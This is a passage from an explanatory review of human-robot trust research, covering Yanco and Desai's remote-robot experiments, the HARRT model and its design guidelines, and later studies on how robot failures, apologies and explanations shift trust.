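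By "improve", the team may instead have meant that trust became more accurate, not necessarily higher. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) discussed this kind of accuracy in a two-page paper at the same conference, *Robot confidence and trust alignment*. They argued that an operator's real-time trust should ideally follow the robot's performance, which would limit both over-trust and under-trust and help the operator and robot work together more efficiently. On the box course, an over-trusting operator would keep reporting steady trust while the robot passed boxes on the wrong side, and an under-trusting one would remain wary long after the robot had started reading correctly again. The paper describes measures for tracking this alignment during a run.

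The AUTC does not measure how closely trust matches the robot's performance. If an operator's trust falls at two prompts, rises at the next four and falls at the last two, the running totals add up to zero, as they do for someone whose trust never changes. Confidence feedback could therefore have brought trust closer to the robot's performance without changing the average AUTC. Testing this would require comparing each answer with how reliable the robot was at the time.

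## The model built from the experiments, and what later studies found

Desai's 2012 doctoral dissertation combined these results with those of several other experiments to produce the HARRT model (Human interaction with Autonomous Remote Robots for Teleoperation). Yanco and colleagues presented the model in their 2016 chapter, along with 14 guidelines for designers.

HARRT is a set of regressions drawn as a graph. Each node is something the team measured or changed, such as trust on Muir's scale, workload, wrong turns, perceived risk or the operator's age. Two of the nodes are each the answer to a single question about attitudes to risk. A solid arrow between two nodes means they rise and fall together, and a dashed arrow means one falls as the other rises.

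The graph lets a designer trace indirect effects. For example, confidence feedback seemed to directly affect only workload and control allocation. Better control allocation then led to fewer mistakes. But a regression shows only that two quantities vary together, so the direction of an arrow is often the team's interpretation. The evidence for causation is stronger where an arrow starts from something the experimenters changed, though even there the groups could differ in other ways, as they did in age in the feedback experiment.

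### What the other experiments added

In one experiment, the team changed the interface to reduce operators' situation awareness, or their knowledge of what was happening around the robot. In another, the team made the driving easier. In a third, people came back for several sessions, and the team compared those who were familiar with robots with those who were not.

| Outcome | Poorer situation awareness | Easier driving | Familiarity with robots |
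|---|---|---|---|
| Control allocation | Better | Better | Better |
| Trust | Higher | No effect | Lower |
| Workload | Higher | No reduction | Higher |
| Mode switches | More | More, but not listed as significant | Fewer |

With poorer situation awareness, operators took longer and used full autonomy more. The team suspects that operators had little choice, because steering was so hard. Their trust in the robot also rose, which was unexpected. The team attributes this to their heavier reliance on autonomy, which would reverse the order Muir proposed, in which trust leads to use. But the same operators rated the robot's performance lower. It is odd to trust a robot more while thinking it does its job worse, so the trust questionnaire may partly have measured how much people depended on the robot.

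The improvement in control allocation doesn't necessarily mean that these operators made better judgements. Over the five runs, the best strategy uses full autonomy for 80% of the course, so almost anything that makes people use autonomy more will bring them closer to that strategy.

The team's publications differ on whether task performance got worse. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) found in *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots* that performance fell even when the automation was working reliably. The 2016 chapter reports no significant difference in performance, but it says this in a discussion of how operators rated the robot, so it may mean only the robot's performance. It also reports longer completion times, which are a form of worse performance.

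The project report on Grantome lists the finding that lower situation awareness increases trust but doesn't mention these drawbacks, so a designer who read only the report might think hiding information is a good way to win trust. The first of the 14 guidelines is not to do this deliberately, because it can harm safety and performance. Others are to postpone non-critical tasks when the operator's view is poor, and to teach operators that a poor view doesn't mean the robot is performing badly.

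Operators with an easier driving task allocated control better, although the team had expected them to do more of the steering themselves, which would have taken them further from the best strategy. They also hit fewer objects, finished sooner and made fewer wrong turns. The team suspects that the operators used their spare attention to watch the robot, which would explain why their workload did not fall. Easier driving alone would reduce collisions and save time, so the better control allocation is stronger evidence that operators supervised the robot more closely.

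In the long-term experiment, no measure differed significantly between the second and sixth sessions. Yanco and colleagues conclude that designers can predict an operator's behaviour over the short term from the first interactions. However, the comparison leaves out the first session, when people are likely to learn the most. Stable averages can also hide individual changes that cancel out. The team did find significant similarities between sessions, which makes the conclusion more credible.

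People familiar with robots trusted this one less, both during and after the run, and saw more risk in the task. They allocated control better but performed no better overall. They also switched modes less often. Operators given confidence feedback had switched more often, and they too came closer to the best strategy, so the number of switches is a poor guide to how well someone allocates control. Yanco still lists accounting for people's experience with other robots as an open question in the field.

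Older operators tended to stay in the mode they were comfortable with. The team links this to a lower willingness to take risks, since age correlated with answers to several of the risk questions. Older participants also often said the payment mattered less to them. Payment was the main thing participants stood to lose, so a weaker incentive to switch at the right time may explain some of the age difference. The guidelines recommend training older operators more and carefully explaining the risks to younger ones.

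### Is trust really separate from control allocation?

Yanco and colleagues report that trust and control allocation are not directly correlated for remote robots, and describe this as a primary difference from earlier automation. The table partly supports this claim. Control allocation improved in all three comparisons and with confidence feedback. Across these four cases, trust rose in one, fell in another and did not change in the other two.

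But this doesn't directly test Muir's claim that people use automation more when they trust it more. In these experiments, "better" control allocation means allocation closer to the best strategy, which isn't necessarily more use of autonomy. An operator who distrusts the robot and takes over only when it is failing uses autonomy less than one who never takes over, but allocates control better. In the experiment on situation awareness, where the team did report a change in the use of autonomy, trust and use rose together, as Muir would have predicted.

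The missing correlation may be specific to this task rather than true of remote robots in general. The task pushed everyone towards full autonomy, and the team concedes that this made the effects of lost trust less noticeable. In most balanced operations, the team expects a loss of trust to affect control allocation, performance and workload too. The team also overstates the contrast with earlier research on automation by writing that it had always observed the correlation, since Lee and Moray had found exceptions in 1991.

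A more recent experiment found the conventional link between trust and reliance. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people could let a robot deliver medicine autonomously or control it by hand. The researchers fitted a model in which trust was either high or low, and people were more likely to rely on the robot when their trust was high or the task was less complex. After a manual delivery, someone with high trust had a 0.86 probability of moving to low trust, so use may also affect trust. The effect of trust on people's choices may be clearer here because choosing a mode for a whole delivery is easier than switching in the middle of a drive while searching for victims.

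### Early failures and recovery

Two of the guidelines are based on the finding that early drops in reliability did lasting harm to trust during the run. Guideline 11 requires the first part of every interaction to be stable, if necessary through a short, controlled session. Guideline 12 calls for corrective steps after an early drop, such as explaining its cause. Guideline 11 goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the team never tested a robot that failed immediately.

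A robot can't use HARRT to decide when to take such steps. Yanco and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't predict an operator's current level of trust while the robot is in use, although the project set out to build one that could. They think HARRT works best for predicting how trust will develop, and that someone could adapt it to run in real time.

Later researchers have measured the size of individual changes in trust. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, gave 75 people a 40-question memory test. Participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from a computer that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and gave a final answer. After learning whether they were right, they rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100.

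A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, while a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. Recovering from one error took about three correct recommendations, which fits the slow recovery in the robot experiment. The study did not test the effect of the timing of errors, because the errors did not come in planned early or late blocks.

People's own performance also affected their trust. Their trust in the computer fell by 5.0 points when its error led them to change a right answer to a wrong one, but by 3.7 when they kept their right answer. A correct recommendation raised trust more among people who had been wrong at first. This may help explain why trust in the 2012 robot experiment was so closely tied to the operators' own actions.

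Two questionnaires given at the end detected differences in the computer's reliability about as well as the last rating did. This supports Lewis and colleagues' view that a questionnaire is adequate when a machine errs at a steady rate.

Yang and colleagues also describe a model, developed in related work, in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1. A simplified, invented version shows why timing could matter during a run but not after it. Suppose that trust is the share of successes in a running tally, that a failure counts double, and that an operator starts with three points for success and one for failure:

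| Order of events | Trust before the failure | Trust after the failure | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, then ten successes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Ten successes, then one failure | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The early failure lowers trust more when it happens, and trust stays lower until the last event, but it ends the run at the same level either way. This resembles the 2013 result for early drops.

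Dekarske and colleagues let 65 people rate their trust whenever they liked while a simulated robot arm put blocks on a rack. The screen showed which of two control programs was running, one that always placed the blocks correctly or one that misplaced half of them. People moved the trust slider during 556 of 2,061 grasps, by an average of 16.3 points up with the reliable program and 14.7 points down with the unreliable one. These changes are about equal in size, unlike those in Yang's results. But the unreliable program's average includes its correct placements, so it doesn't measure the effect of a failure.

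The timing of the ratings is more informative. According to the fitted model, people were about seven to ten times as likely to give a rating at any given moment after the arm had placed the block as before. They also gave most of their ratings during the last of the four grasps in each trial. This was partly for convenience, since no further grasp was coming to hurry them, but it also suggests that people collect evidence before they revise their trust, which would be one source of the inertia in the robot experiments.

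*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) argues that trust changes both in jumps after particular events and continuously between them. The 2013 method recorded only the direction of each change, so it could not distinguish jumps from continuous changes.

### Which failures do the most harm

Every planned failure on the box course was a wrong turn. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), Violette, Wu and colleagues compared several kinds of failure in an online experiment with 326 people. Participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (complete confidence in the coin) to +5 (complete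 confidence in the robot).

| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze before picking it up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The evidence that these failures differ is weak, because the result just missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence after a correction for multiple tests. For the thermos, 42% of viewers thought the robot had succeeded.

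A wrong turn is most like the last three failures, in which the robot smoothly carried out the wrong plan, so operators on the box course may have seen a relatively mild type of failure. But they heard a message about every wrong turn and lost points for it, so they were much less likely to overlook one than someone watching a thermos go into the trash.

After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. This recovery was much quicker than in the 2013 experiment, but participants had seen at most one failure, not a robot that failed throughout a third of a course. People whose first video ended in failure still had a lower average score than the rest, 3.88 compared with 4.58. That gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure, because they had seen only two successes by then, while the others had seen three. All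 the failures came in the first video, so the study can't show whether early failures are worse than late ones.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. Trust fell less when the robot repeated the same failure than when it failed in different ways. The box course used the same failure throughout, so a robot with more varied faults might lose more trust than Yanco's did. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite work by Nesset and others in which the first failure reduced trust the most. This only partly supports the advice to prevent early failures, since a robot that fails late also has a first failure.

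### A claim about 20 interactions

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) credits the 2013 experiment with showing that operators' trust comes to match a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions. The abstract of the paper by Desai and colleagues does not give this figure, and the team's other accounts of the results give little reason to believe it, since they describe trust that lagged behind changes in reliability and recovered slowly after early drops. The figure may come from the roughly 20 questions about trust that operators answered in each run, but the number of questions does not measure how quickly their trust adjusted.

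Kalluri's list of sources for the simulation's settings does not include the 2013 paper, so the simulation doesn't depend on this claim. In the simulation, the most productive team ended with the lowest trust, and the team with the least reliable robots ended with the highest. The simulated people in those teams started with trust levels of 20 and 70 out of 100, so the final difference partly reflects the starting values and isn't clear support for HARRT's separation of trust from performance.

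### Explanations, apologies and self-assessment

Yanco's team suspected that confidence feedback had failed to raise trust because it gave no reason for the robot's mistakes. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, the robot sometimes ignored its failure, sometimes apologised and said that something might have gone wrong, and sometimes named the mistake. People rated it higher when it apologised or named the mistake than when it ignored the failure. The robot could therefore get a better rating without giving a reason, though an apology after a failure is quite different from a confidence level on a screen. The robot also corrected some of the mistakes it named, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the correction.

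Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite research by Yanco's collaborator Gregory LeMasurier and others, who found that detailed explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements, as guideline 12 would suggest. But in the work by Nesset and others, a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had made no response. This fits the warning in the 2016 chapter that corrective steps have drawbacks of their own.

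The best time for such a step is less clear. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) studied whether people would follow a robot after it had tried to repair their trust, and found that a delayed attempt worked better than an early one. This is compatible with Guideline 12, which concerns failures early in an interaction and doesn't specify how soon the robot should respond. Someone following a robot guide can only follow it or go another way, while Yanco's operators could leave the robot in charge and take over at any moment. Distrust may affect behaviour more directly when people don't have that option.

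People also differ in what restores their trust in a robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that a robot's expressions after an error made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. Optimistic participants tolerated single errors, while pessimistic ones cared most about seeing the robot correct itself.

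Yanco has continued to work on these problems. In *Feedback Methods in HRI* (2018), Agrawal and Yanco studied how feedback methods affect real-time trust and workload, two of the main outcomes in the 2013 experiment. In 2020, Yanco, Steinfeld and others published a chapter on how robots should communicate during failures, which Yanco presents as work on feedback for bystanders. A larger project, SUCCESS, develops ways for machines to assess their past, current and future performance and to report it in anything from a yes or no to a full explanation. These methods could give robots a real confidence signal, which the experimenters had to simulate in 2013.
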